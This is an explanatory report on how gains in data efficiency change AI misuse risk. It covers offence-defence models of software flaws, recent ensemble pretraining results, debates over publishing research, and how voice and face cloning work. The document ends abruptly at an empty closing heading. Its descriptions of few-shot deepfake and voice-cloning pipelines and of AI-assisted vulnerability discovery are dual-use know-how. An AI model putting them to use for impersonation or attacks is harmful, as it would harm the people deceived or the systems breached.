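# Data efficiency and misuse risk: how defensive measures determine the net effect

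## What data efficiency is and why it bears on misuse

Data efficiency is how well a machine-learning system performs for a given amount of training data. It rises when a system needs less data to perform as well as before. Training data are the examples a system learns from, such as labelled photographs for an image classifier, recorded speech for a voice model, or text for a language model. Performance is the system's score on a task, which researchers normally measure on examples that were not in the training data. Computer scientists also use the term "sample efficiency", which means nearly the same thing as data efficiency.

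Data is often scarce or expensive to collect. An ancient language has a limited number of surviving texts, medical tests cost money, and robots wear out as they gather their own data. Much research therefore aims to train systems on less data. In transfer learning, a developer trains a system on a large related dataset before training it on the small dataset for the intended task. In active learning, the developer has people label only the most informative examples.

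This research also bears on misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Most people cannot build a harmful tool that takes a million training examples. If it takes a thousand, far more people can build it, and the chance grows that one of them wants to do damage. Data efficiency also helps defenders. A small company can train a fraud detector it previously lacked the data for, and a large company can improve the one it has. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) discuss both effects and conclude that the net effect on misuse depends on how much defensive measures improve. A defensive measure is anything technical, organisational or legal that makes an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful.

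### The curve from data to performance

The model in the 2020 paper starts from a function p = f(d), where d is the quantity of training data and p is the performance a system reaches with it (higher is better). Tucker and colleagues make two assumptions about the shape of f.

The first is that more data always improves performance: if d′ > d, then f(d′) > f(d). The second is that returns eventually diminish. Past some amount of data m, a fixed addition Δ is worth less to an actor who already has more. In symbols, for any d′ > d > m,

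f(d′ + Δ) − f(d′) < f(d + Δ) − f(d).

The thousandth photograph of a zebra improves a classifier less than the first. The paper acknowledges that both assumptions are stronger than the argument needs. The first assumption can also fail in practice. In one experiment the paper cites, performance barely changed when the dataset grew but the model stayed the same size.

A gain in data efficiency replaces f with a better function, and the paper gives two simple versions. In the additive version, the new function is f(d + c), with c greater than zero, as if everyone had received the same c extra examples. This version fits transfer learning and simulated data, where data from elsewhere substitutes for some amount of real data. In the multiplicative version, the new function is f(a·d), with a greater than one, so d examples now give the result that a·d examples gave before. This version fits better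 sensors and active learning. Both are cases of the general form f(g(d)), where g(d) is always larger than d.

Two effects follow. The performance effect is that an actor with d examples gets higher performance from the same data. Since g(d) > d and f always rises, f(g(d)) > f(d). The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance because it takes fewer resources. If g is continuous, some d′ < d satisfies g(d′) ≥ d, so an actor with d′ examples now does at least as well as an actor with d examples did before.

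On a graph of performance against data, the performance effect moves the curve up and the access effect moves it left, but both describe the same shift. Nobody can have the access effect without the performance effect, at least while everyone has the same algorithms. Whoever had more data before the gain still has the better system after it.

### A tenfold gain, worked through

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) found that error falls as a power of training-set size across a wide range of applications and model types. The exponent differed between applications, and theory, which had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1, was a poor guide to it. If a system's error rate is d to the power −0.25, where d is the training-set size, halving the error takes sixteen times as much data.

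If data efficiency rises tenfold in the multiplicative version, so that each example has the effect that ten had before, every actor's error falls to 56 per cent of its previous level.

| Examples held | Error before | Error after | Average successes before a first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.178 | 0.10 | from about 5 to 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.056 | from 9 to about 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.018 | from about 31 to 55 |

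Suppose a harmful tool becomes usable at an error of 0.10, and a gain in data efficiency cuts the number of examples needed to build one from 10,000 to 1,000. Everyone with between 1,000 and 10,000 examples becomes a new potential builder. The same gain lowers the error for a holder of a million examples, perhaps an email provider with years of recorded attacks, from 0.032 to 0.018.

The data-rich actor's gain is smaller than the newcomer's, 0.014 against 0.078, but it adds more to the average number of tasks completed before the first mistake, shown in the last column of the table. That number is p/(1 − p) for a system that performs a task correctly with probability p. It rises by about twenty-five for the data-rich actor and about four for the newcomer. Tucker and colleagues use this formula to argue that small improvements near perfection can be worth a great deal. The right measure depends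 on the job. A fraudster who sends ten thousand messages can tolerate many failures, but a filter that handles a billion messages a day needs a very low failure rate.

Thresholds also matter for defenders. Suppose the email provider can switch on automatic blocking only when the error is below 0.02, because a higher error would stop too much legitimate mail. The tenfold gain then gets the provider and the newcomer past their thresholds at the same time. If the provider's threshold were 0.01, the newcomer would have a working tool while the provider still couldn't switch on automatic blocking.

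In the additive version, everyone gets help worth 9,000 extra examples. The newcomer's error again falls to 0.10, but the error of the actor with a million examples falls by less than a quarter of one per cent. This kind of help benefits almost only those who had little data, so it closes most of the gap between a data-poor attacker and a data-rich defender. A pre-trained model that anyone can download provides roughly this kind of help. Many defenders, such as a hospital's two-person security team, are also data-poor and gain as much as the attacker does. Some data-rich actors, such as a state that runs mass surveillance, are not defenders.

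If error scales with the amount of data to the power of −0.25, a multiplicative gain in data efficiency makes each further example less valuable. After a tenfold gain, one more example reduces the error by only 56 per cent as much as it would have before, because diminishing returns outweigh the benefit of each example counting for ten. This also contradicts the reasoning of Tucker and colleagues on surveillance, which is that the gain makes each further example more valuable and would therefore give firms and governments a reason to collect more.

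### What decides the net effect

The 2020 paper discusses misuse in only a few paragraphs. It argues that the more actors have a capability, the more likely it is that one of them is malicious, and it lists cyberattacks, surveillance and election interference among the possible misuses. It attributes deepfakes, forged video or audio of real people, to high data efficiency, since few people could make one if it took thousands of hours of footage. The paper also argues that defenders can counter many malicious uses, and that as data efficiency rises, more defenders gain the means to do so and the best defences get stronger.

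Tucker and colleagues say the net effect depends on three things. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending in a particular domain and for particular actors. The second is adoption, the extent to which existing defensive measures are used where they are needed. The third is whether attackers' or defenders' capabilities grow faster as data efficiency rises. Which side gains faster can change as data efficiency continues to rise, as in what Garfinkel and Dafoe call offence-then-defence scaling, where growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

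Software that finds security flaws automatically can help an attacker break into a system or help a developer repair it before release. Even if both have equally good tools, the outcome depends on whether one missed flaw is enough for the attacker (offence-defence balance), whether developers run the tool and customers install the repairs (adoption), and whether the next improvement reveals more flaws that the attacker will find before the developer does (relative scaling).

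The paper measures none of the three, and it introduces them as examples, so there may be others. It does establish, fairly securely, the narrower point that the number of people who can build a harmful tool is not enough to determine whether misuse will rise, because the change that increases this number also changes the obstacles those people face.

The model has no term for the cost of computing power, which has since become important. In the worked example, the newcomer with 1,000 examples therefore gets the tenfold gain at no extra computing cost.

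### How recent gains in data efficiency work

Developers of language models face a shortage of data. The computing power they use for pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent, according to figures in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) argues that high-quality text, rather than computing power, now limits pre-training. Much recent research therefore aims to get more out of a fixed stock of text by using more computing power.

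Kim and colleagues at Stanford limited themselves to 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text but set no limit on computation. Training on the same text repeatedly helps up to a point, after which the model overfits, meaning that it keeps improving on text it has seen but gets worse on text it has not. Larger models overfit too. With the standard method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) did worse than one with 600 million.

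Their first remedy was regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training text. They used weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, and found that the best setting for their largest models was about thirty times the usual one. With that change, larger models did better again. Their second remedy was an ensemble. They trained several models separately on the same text, each from a different random start, and averaged the models' predictions.

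*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) explains why averaging models helps. In the paper's experiments, a single model performed best after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the text and then deteriorated. Part of a model's error comes from the text and is shared by every model trained on it. The rest is specific to each model, and in the paper's theory this part grows with long training. Averaging E models divides the model-specific part by E and leaves the shared part unchanged, so an ensemble can train for longer before it deteriorates.

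Kim and colleagues measured data efficiency by estimating how much text the standard method would need to do equally well. It would need 2.29 times as much to match regularisation alone, and 5.17 times as much to match regularisation with ensembles. Both figures are extrapolations to unlimited computation, with infinitely large models and, for the ensemble, infinitely many of them. For the best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, the factor was 3.75. They repeated the exercise with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that the advantage holds with more data. Those curves have exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, close to the one in the worked example. They also have a floor, because no amount of text makes the next word fully predictable, so real gains near the floor are smaller than the example implies.

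In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further with 100 million tokens. They built their ensemble from a few long training runs instead of training every member from scratch. Each time a run settled, they saved a copy of the model and then pushed the run into a new region. After a warm-up, each copy also learned from the predictions of the copy before it, a form of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Finally, they used a small set of held-back text to decide how much weight to give each copy. The method improved data efficiency by a factor of about 12 with 256 passes through the text, and about 12.9 with 960 passes.

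The 12.9 and 5.17 figures are not directly comparable because they use different baselines. Mandal and colleagues measured against reference runs from nanochat, a small open training project, while Kim's group measured against a baseline it tuned separately for each amount of text. A simpler ensemble of eight models already scored about 10 on the nanochat scale, so the new techniques account for a modest part of the 12.9.

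### Who gets the gains first

These gains require a lot of computation. The largest q0 run processed 96 billion tokens of text, counting repeats, to match what the reference method got from about 1.3 billion different tokens. Going from 256 to 960 passes took nearly four times the computation and raised the gain from 12 to 12.9. Running the ensemble also takes a lot of computation because every model in it has to process every request, although distilling it into a single small model can keep most of the benefit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds more generally that, with the text fixed, performance approaches a limit that further training cannot pass.

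An actor with little data and little computing power therefore gains less than the 2020 model suggests. Pilz, Heim and Brown applied the same two effects to computing in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). In their model, the largest investor reaches a new capability first. Smaller actors reach it after further improvements, when the largest investor has already moved on to more advanced capabilities. Gains in data efficiency that require computation should spread in the same order, which weakens or at least delays the access effect.

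Computing power is a low barrier to building a narrow tool on somebody else's model, but a high one to training a leading model from scratch. One of Kim's experiments resembles what a small group would probably do, which is to specialise an existing model. The team took an open model of 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for the usual method with 73 billion tokens. A single model trained on the same 4 billion tokens scored 35.8 per cent, so getting the full saving in data took several models. Eight small models are still within the means of a university department or a well-funded criminal group.

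Some improvements save computation as well as data. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which a model first trained on about 160 million tokens of artificial patterns, with no human text, and then learned real text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. According to the essay, improvements that save both will probably become rarer, and further savings in data will require more and more computation.

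It is also unclear how much of the recent progress in AI comes from data efficiency in the narrow sense. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argued in its newsletter in 2026 that most of the measured progress in AI software may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Under the 2020 definition, better data counts as a gain in data efficiency because the model learns more from each example. But better data is harder for other actors to obtain than a training technique they can read about, because a collection of expert demonstrations, for example, belongs to whoever paid the experts.

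### The distance to human learning

In the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel compares how much data people and models learn from. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is towards the top of the range those figures allow. With 10 trillion training tokens, the difference would be 50,000-fold. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) estimates that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a language model.

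Kim's group also worked with a budget of 200 million tokens, and q0 used half of that. After 960 passes, the q0 ensemble correctly answered 49 per cent of the questions on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science where guessing would get about a quarter right. A twelvefold gain is small compared with a gap of this size.

Patel concludes that people learn from less data than models because they are on a different scaling curve, and argues that three other explanations fall short. The human genome is about 3 gigabytes, far too small to hold the parameters of a leading model, which counts against the idea that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training. People born blind or deaf are no less intelligent, which suggests that the extra data from sight and sound doesn't explain the gap. The brain's large size may help, since larger models learn from less data, but on the best-known estimates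 of how performance scales, even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data for the same result.

*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes the comparison between human and machine data efficiency. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, while the machine in the comparison starts from nothing. The essay cites an experiment in which researchers disguised the familiar cues in a simple video game, such as ladders and recognisable objects. This raised the time players needed to finish from under two minutes to more than twenty. Similarly, a large language model can often pick up a new notation from a single example because it has already learned a great deal in training.

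For misuse, the essay's distinction matters more than the size of the gap. Someone who wants a harmful tool seldom needs to repeat the trillions of tokens of pre-training if they can adapt a capable existing model. The relevant quantity is the extra data for the particular task, which can be very small. Patel's point still applies at this stage, though more weakly. Even after pre-training, models need far more examples than an educated adult to become reliable at a new skill.

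It is unclear whether anyone will find a method that learns as people do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI systems doing AI research could produce one, which would need no more examples than a person does to learn a new skill. The method would presumably appear first in a large data centre. But if it needed little computing power to run, there would be little reason to expect actors with large amounts of computing power to stay ahead, and the access effect would be far larger than in the tenfold example.

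## A model of the net effect when attackers and defenders both improve

Tucker and colleagues left open whether attackers' or defenders' capabilities grow faster as data efficiency rises. A year earlier, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) had asked a similar question about investment in a conflict. They asked whether attacking becomes easier or harder if two neighbouring countries both double their armies, or if spending on cyberattacks and on cybersecurity both double. In the two cases they model, attacking becomes easier at first and then harder as investment grows, a pattern called offence-then-defence scaling.

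The result carries over to data efficiency if investment means capability rather than money. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a tool that finds twice as many software flaws per hour has the same effect as twice as many hours of work, so a performance effect that reaches everyone raises both sides' investment at once. They write that technology can also shift the offence-defence balance by creating a new form of conflict, as computers did with cyberattacks, or by changing what a given investment achieves, as the machine gun did for infantry. They think scholars have neglected the effect of quantity, which should become more important because an extra copy of a program costs very little.

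### Success as a function of two investments

The model starts from a contest success function, which economists use to study competition. If A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests and S is a measure of the attack's success, then

E[S] = F(A, D),

where E[S] is the success the attacker can expect. S might be the area of land an army captures or the number of flaws a hacker can exploit.

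Earlier scholars of international relations usually expressed the balance as a single ratio. Under Sean Lynn-Jones's definition, the ratio is 3:1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million. This implies that an attacker would need $6 million to defeat a defender who has spent $2 million, but the ratio may change as both sides spend more. A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gets little protection, because invaders can go round the wall. With twice the money, it could wall off the whole border and get far more than twice the protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost. They think France might have fared better against the German invasion of 1940 if both countries had had twice the resources.

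They therefore let the balance depend on how much the defender invests, and they measure it in two ways. First, they track the attacker's success as both investments grow at a fixed ratio. Second, they hold the attacker's success fixed and track how the defender's investment compares with the smallest investment that gives the attacker that success.

### Expected zero-days

Their cyber case concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. The defender represents everyone with an interest in repairing the software. Both sides search a system with N flaws over a fixed period, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, so the defender is no more likely to have found a flaw that the attacker finds than any other flaw.

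The attacker finds A flaws, or all N if A is larger than N. The defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of the flaws, so the attacker can expect the same share of their own finds to be zero-days:

E[S] = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D))/N.

If the system has 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort, the attacker has 9 zero-days at an effort of 10, 25 at 50, 9 at 90 and none at 100. At an effort of 10, the attacker knows few flaws, but the defender has missed nearly all of them. At 90, the attacker knows nine times as many, but the defender also knows nine-tenths of them.

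An extra unit of attack effort adds (N − D)/N zero-days, and an extra unit of defence effort removes A/N. When both efforts are 10, these values are 0.9 and 0.1, so equal growth favours the attacker. When both are 90, the values are 0.1 and 0.9, so equal growth favours the defender. The turning point is at an effort of 50, where the two values are equal and each side finds half the flaws.

The second measure shows the same pattern. To find one zero-day on average, the attacker needs 1/9 of the defender's effort when the defender's effort is 10, 1/25 when it is 50, and 1/9 again when it is 90. When it is 99, the attacker has to find all 100 flaws.

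The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, because an attacker is unlikely to find the same ones. In the model, his argument holds at low levels of effort but not at high ones.

### Gaps and saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacking force has to outnumber the defenders where it breaks through, by three to one according to an old rule of thumb, and only a limited number of troops can usefully fight in one place. The attacker chooses where to concentrate its troops, and the defender, who does not know where the attack will come, spreads its own evenly.

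Suppose the front has ten points, each point can hold at most one unit of troops, and the attacker must outnumber the defender two to one at a point to break through. If the armies are equal, the force that breaks through is 0.8 units when each army has 1 unit, 1.2 when each has 2 or 3, and 0.8 when each has 4. It is zero when each has 5, because the defender can then place half a unit at every point, which is enough to hold the front.

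The explanation is the same in both cases. While investment is low, the attacker benefits from gap exploitation, attacking wherever the defender's coverage is thin. As investment grows, the defender approaches defensive saturation, at which point no thin places remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise this to any conflict with an attack surface, meaning the set of points at which an attack could succeed. Four conditions are together sufficient for offence-then-defence scaling, though not necessary:

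- Local defence superiority: an attack on a point that the defender has fully covered achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have a real success at one or more points, because the attacker covers them much better than the defender does.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack achieves something if it succeeds at even one point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

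Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the condition of saturation. They consider a warship that relies on interceptor missiles. If A missiles approach, the ship fires D interceptors, each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A).

If the ratio of interceptors to missiles stays the same, the last factor does not change, so the number of hits grows in proportion to the number of missiles. With two interceptors for each missile and P = 0.8, 4 of 100 missiles get past the interceptors, and 40 of 1,000. The ship could reverse this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that no missile could get through. But a ship can carry only a limited number of interceptors, and they would interfere with or destroy one another long before they reached that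 density. Growth on both sides therefore probably always helps the attacker in missile defence.

Defence against drone swarms looks similar, but defending drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is plausible there, though far from certain. They leave phishing, pathogens and terrorism to future work, so their paper does not establish the pattern for many kinds of misuse that AI might assist.

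### Adding the access effect

The zero-day formula has one attacker, so it covers the performance effect but not the access effect. The following extension adds the access effect, as an illustration that does not come from Garfinkel and Dafoe.

Let k attackers search independently, each finding A of the N flaws at random. One attacker misses a given flaw with probability 1 − A/N, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − A/N)^k. If defenders have dealt with D flaws, the number of remaining flaws that at least one attacker holds is, on average,

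(N − D) · (1 − (1 − A/N)^k).

With 100 flaws, five attackers and everyone's effort at 10, the attackers together hold 36.9 flaws. Suppose a gain in data efficiency then makes search tools cheaper and better, so that the number of attackers, k, rises to 20 and each attacker's effort, A, rises to 50. Almost every flaw is now found by at least one attacker, so the total depends almost entirely on the defenders. It is 90 if they stay at 10, 50 if they match the attackers and 10 if they reach 90. The same spread of tools can therefore raise or lower the total. Defenders have to reach 63 to keep it at 36.9, so matching each attacker's improvement is not enough.

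The turning point also depends on the number of attackers. The table shows the distinct flaws attackers hold when each attacker makes the same effort as the defenders.

| Attackers | Effort 10 | Effort 50 | Effort 90 | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 25 | 9 | 25, at effort 50 |
| 5 | 36.9 | 48.4 | 10 | 58.2, at effort 30 |
| 20 | 79.1 | 50 | 10 | 81.8, at effort 14 |

Together, twenty attackers with poor tools already know most of the flaws, so better tools add little to what the group knows. Equal improvement therefore starts to favour the defenders much sooner than with one attacker, and the peak is more than three times as high.

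Harm may depend on how many attackers have a way in, rather than on how many distinct flaws remain. When defenders have dealt with 90 of the 100 flaws, about ten attackers hold each of the remaining ten. If every attacker's copy counts separately, holdings rise from 45 at the start to 100. By this measure, defenders have to deal with about 96 flaws to be no worse off than before.

D must also count only the flaws that defenders have fixed. A flaw they have found but not fixed is no longer a zero-day in the strict sense, but attackers can still use it. If defenders find 90 flaws and fix a quarter of them, D is 22.5 and the attackers hold 77.5. Such a low rate is realistic. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that outside maintainers had fixed the flaws in only 5 to 26 per cent of the reports they received in bulk.

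### How well the assumptions hold

The zero-day formula compares what each side has found by the end of a period and does not account for the order of events. If an attacker finds a flaw in January and uses it until the defender finds it in December, the formula counts no zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that a model with several rounds would usually show the same pattern, but they did not explore this in depth.

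Two later models account for time by treating flaws as a queue waiting for repair. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* by Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), a flaw stays open until a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. If AI makes attack, defence and the arrival of new flaws all four times as fast, the number of open flaws stays the same, but exploits per unit of time quadruple, because four times as many flaws arrive and each is as likely to be exploited as before.

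*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers attract further attackers to the same flaw. In its baseline, the number of attackers on an open flaw grows at a net rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at an effective rate of 0.20, which accounts for the queue. On average, a flaw is exploited 34 times before defenders patch it. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises the discovery rate to 0.50 and the effective patching rate to 1.20, but it also raises the attackers' growth rate to 0.55. Because that growth rate now exceeds the discovery rate, the few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract enormous numbers of attackers, which makes the expected number of exploits per flaw infinite.

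This result depends heavily on one choice. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which each attacker attracts others, from 0.40 to 0.80, but hold the rate at which attackers leave a flaw after exploiting it at 0.25. If both rates doubled, the attackers' growth rate would be only 0.30, and by the paper's formula the average number of exploits would fall from 34 to about 6.6. The infinite average also disappears in the second version of the model, in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw. The finding that discovery and patching are separate bottlenecks is more useful. In the first version, defenders have to make both faster than the attackers' growth, and improving the faster one does not make up for a slow one.

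The formula also assumes that no new flaws appear. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that real systems usually keep changing. Companies add features, suppliers change their code, and even a repair can introduce a new flaw. In the example with twenty attackers, suppose defenders have fixed 90 flaws and an update then adds 30. If each attacker still finds half of the flaws present, attackers hold about 40 flaws, more than the 36.9 they started with. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders gain the long-run advantage only if they find a large majority of flaws and do so faster than new ones appear.

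The assumption that discoveries are uncorrelated favours the attacker. If both sides use identical tools and each finds 50 of 100 flaws, they may find the same 50, which leaves the attacker with no zero-days instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that discoveries by automated tools might overlap more than those by human experts, which would help defenders. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7 per cent of privately held zero-days in a year.

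AI systems overlap far more in what they find. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports 265 confirmed security flaws found by the models it tested, 85.7 per cent of them by more than one model. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test with 95 known flaws, four different models found 68 in one pass each, only slightly more than the 65 the best model found in four passes. According to the current Linux kernel documentation, anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance should treat it as public, because other people tend to find the same bug at about the same time.

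This overlap helps defenders only if they also search with AI. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared the bugs that AI agents reported in 20 open-source projects with the bugs that maintainers fixed over 18 months. Among bugs of the same type, repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. The study covered all kinds of bugs, not only security flaws, but a project that relies on its usual human maintenance will probably still leave open much of what an attacker's AI can find.

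Saturation is possible only if defenders can reach the end of the list of flaws. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the rate of discovery as C·t^(−α), where t is the time spent searching, C is the initial rate and α determines how quickly the rate falls. If α is above 1, the total number of finds approaches a limit, and if it is below 1, the total keeps growing. In the experiments the paper draws on, α was between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers, which are programs that feed altered inputs to software until it crashes. It was about 0.4 for people who report flaws to companies for payment. At that value, a group that starts by finding six flaws a week still finds about one every two weeks after ten years.

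Lohn and Jackson infer that AI systems as inventive as people would keep finding flaws for years, which could help attackers more than defenders. They acknowledge that a program has a finite number of flaws, but Lbath and colleagues see no sign in public records that flaws are running out.

Defenders may not need to find every flaw. If everyone finds easy flaws before hard ones, a defender who has searched further than any attacker already knows every flaw the attackers know, even if thousands of harder ones remain. A strong correlation between attackers' and defenders' discoveries can therefore make up for an incomplete search, provided that the defender searches first and repairs the flaws found.

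Another problem is that the model gives all defenders the same level of effort. Murphy and Stone argue that reasoning about scaling assumes defenders respond to risk by investing, and that a large share of companies do not. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. An update doesn't protect a company until the company installs it, so the company's own D stays low however many flaws the software's maker has fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, while attackers face no such constraint.

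### When publishing research helps attackers more than defenders

The model takes k, A and D as given. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine how publishing research changes what each side can do. They ask only whether publication does more to promote misuse or to prevent it, and set aside the other benefits of open science.

How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers, and partly on whether they can apply it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or further expertise. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A new idea mainly helps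 experts who were close to finding it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it, and trained weights help those who could not have paid for the training. In the k-attacker model, releasing weights mostly raises k, while publishing an insight mostly raises A for attackers who are already capable.

Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason to publish, since every group could make the same argument. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

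Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to apply it. For them, the value of publication also depends on whether an effective defence exists and how easily it can be deployed. The owner of a website can repair a flaw for every visitor at once. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every building that had one. For some technologies, there is hardly any defence to deploy. For example, the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone protect people from nuclear weapons.

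Shevlane and Dafoe use the debate over GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019, to show how AI researchers had borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI at first withheld the trained weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

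Critics of OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 drew on the same field. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code, arguing that malicious actors could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders needed one to study. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team later released a language model in full, he accepted that there were dangers and argued that they were a reason for more openness. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common before disclosing a software flaw.

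Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments work for software flaws because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy achieves little. AI misuse more often exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice or assuming that a person wrote a fluent message. These habits are useful, and no update can remove them. If researchers only warn people that text may be fake, readers have to check more of what they read and may come to distrust true information too.

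The main technical defence against machine-written text was detection, and a model that writes fake news can also help to recognise it. But when the Grover team removed the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector first trained on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way. Even a good detector may be too expensive to run everywhere, or may flag too many genuine messages.

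The replication at Brown shows that people trained in AI could obtain the knowledge without OpenAI's help. It is weaker evidence about fraudsters without that training, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging the risk by the most capable attackers alone. Some likely defenders, such as Facebook, employed many AI researchers and could probably have discovered the relevant insights themselves. In such a case, publication might add a lot to k and little to D.

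The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. It measures none of its factors, so this is a judgement about typical cases, and an unusually cheap and effective defence could reverse it in a particular case. The low repair rates for bulk reports also suggest that software is often harder to defend than the comparison assumes, because a patch can take weeks to write and maintainers may not have the time.

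## Cloned voices and faces

Tucker and colleagues cite a deepfake system built in 2019 as an example of high data efficiency. It needed as few as 32 video frames of the person it imitated, rather than thousands of hours of footage. Those frames amount to little more than a second of ordinary video, less than a typical holiday clip posted online.

### How cloning from a short sample works

A developer first trains a general model on recordings of many people. The model learns what faces or voices have in common, such as how lips move during speech, and how they differ. A user then supplies a short sample of one person. The system reduces the sample to a compact description of that person and generates new video or speech to match it.

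Egor Zakharov and colleagues at Samsung's AI centre in Moscow built the 2019 system and trained it on videos of several thousand people. One network turned a few frames of a person into a list of numbers describing their appearance, whatever their pose. Another network, the generator, used those numbers and an outline of where the eyes, mouth and jaw should be to draw the person's face in that position. Brief extra training on the 32 frames sharpened the likeness. To make the face talk, the user took the outlines from a video of someone else talking.

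Voice cloning works in much the same way. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight voice model from the company Zyphra. Its speaker encoder turns a recording into 192 numbers. The developers trained the encoder to tell speakers apart, so the numbers mostly describe the voice rather than the words. The main model takes these numbers and a text and produces a sequence of audio codes, which a decoder turns into sound.

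In most training examples, the main model received 1 to 60 seconds of a person speaking and the text of another passage from the same recording, and had to predict how that person spoke the passage. After training, it could imitate people it had never heard. In a later stage, it learned to work from the 192 numbers as well as from the clip. The numbers gave a closer match, especially for noisy recordings, where similarity to the speaker was 77.3 out of 100, compared with 58.1 for the raw clip.

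Zyphra trained its model on 6.1 million hours of speech, about 700 years of audio, and made ten passes over it. To clone a voice, a user needs a clip of at most a minute. Cloning therefore still takes a vast amount of data, but whoever trained the general model supplies nearly all of it, much as in the additive version of the 2020 model.

A developer who already has a general model can add voice cloning with little extra training. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) starts with a model that generates video with sound but gives no control over whose voice it uses. The researchers added one layer, trained the model for a comparatively short time and supplied a short recording of the target. In a test with 30 speakers, the result resembled the target's voice more closely than the output of five specialised cloning systems did.

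### From 32 frames to one

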